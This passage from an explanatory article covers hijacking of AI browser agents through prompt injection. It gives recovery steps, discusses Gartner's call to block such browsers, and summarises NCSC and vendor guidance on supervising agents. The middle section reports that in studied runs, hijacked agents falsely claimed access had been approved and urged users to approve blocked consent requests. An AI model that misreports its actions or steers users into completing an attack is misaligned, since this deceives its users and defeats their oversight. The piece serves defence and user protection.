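After a suspected hijack, the user should stop the task, turn off the tool, and switch to another device or a clean browser profile. They should then secure their email account, because an attacker with access to it can reset other passwords. This means changing the email password, ending all sessions, and checking the recovery address, phone number and forwarding rules. The user should do the same for any other account that the tool could have reached or that accepts emailed codes.

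Ending sessions doesn't remove all of an attacker's access. In Zenity's attack, the attacker would have kept access to the shared Drive files, and an application approved on a consent screen can also keep its access. The user therefore needs to remove unfamiliar people from shared files, and unfamiliar applications and webhooks from each account. They should also replace any password, access key or card number that the tool could have read.

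The tool's summary is an unreliable record of what happened. In two of Hossen's runs, the agent reported approving access that the server had refused. In 49 of the 53 runs where the server blocked a consent request, the agent's final answer included an instruction to approve it, which would have completed the attack. The account's activity log is more reliable. Chrome's history also marks the sites that Gemini visited, and the Claude extension keeps a history of permissions.

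### Avoid these tools or supervise them?

In December 2025, the research company Gartner advised organisations to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Thurrott's *Gartner: All AI Browsers Should be Blocked for Foreseeable Future* notes that Gartner's definition includes Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows. An employer following this advice might therefore have to turn off features in an existing browser as well as ban new ones. Gartner was concerned, among other things, that staff would have an AI browser complete their compulsory cybersecurity training, according to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) objected that the ban treated a symptom instead of the underlying problem.

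Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who first advised people to avoid these tools and later advised caution, also argue against relying on users to supervise them. They cite earlier research showing that people often miss or ignore warnings.

Government guidance on AI agents in general advises limiting their use, not banning them completely. In May 2026, the UK's NCSC and its counterparts in the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand urged organisations to start cautiously (Doyle, *NCSC warns organisations not to rush into agentic AI*, 2026). The NCSC says an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions (quoted in Greenberg, *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*). On 20 August, it also advised organisations to limit agents' access, run them in sandboxes, keep people actively involved and be able to shut agents down (MLex,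 *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026).

Google calls monitoring the most important protection when using Gemini's auto browse. That is hard to accept if monitoring means watching every click, given the evidence on approval fatigue. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* also notes that agents can act faster than people can review. Supervision is more realistic if software limits what the tool can reach and asks the user about only a few consequential actions.

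Even then, Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. It gives the same advice about sites that contain other people's personal information, which would include most email inboxes.
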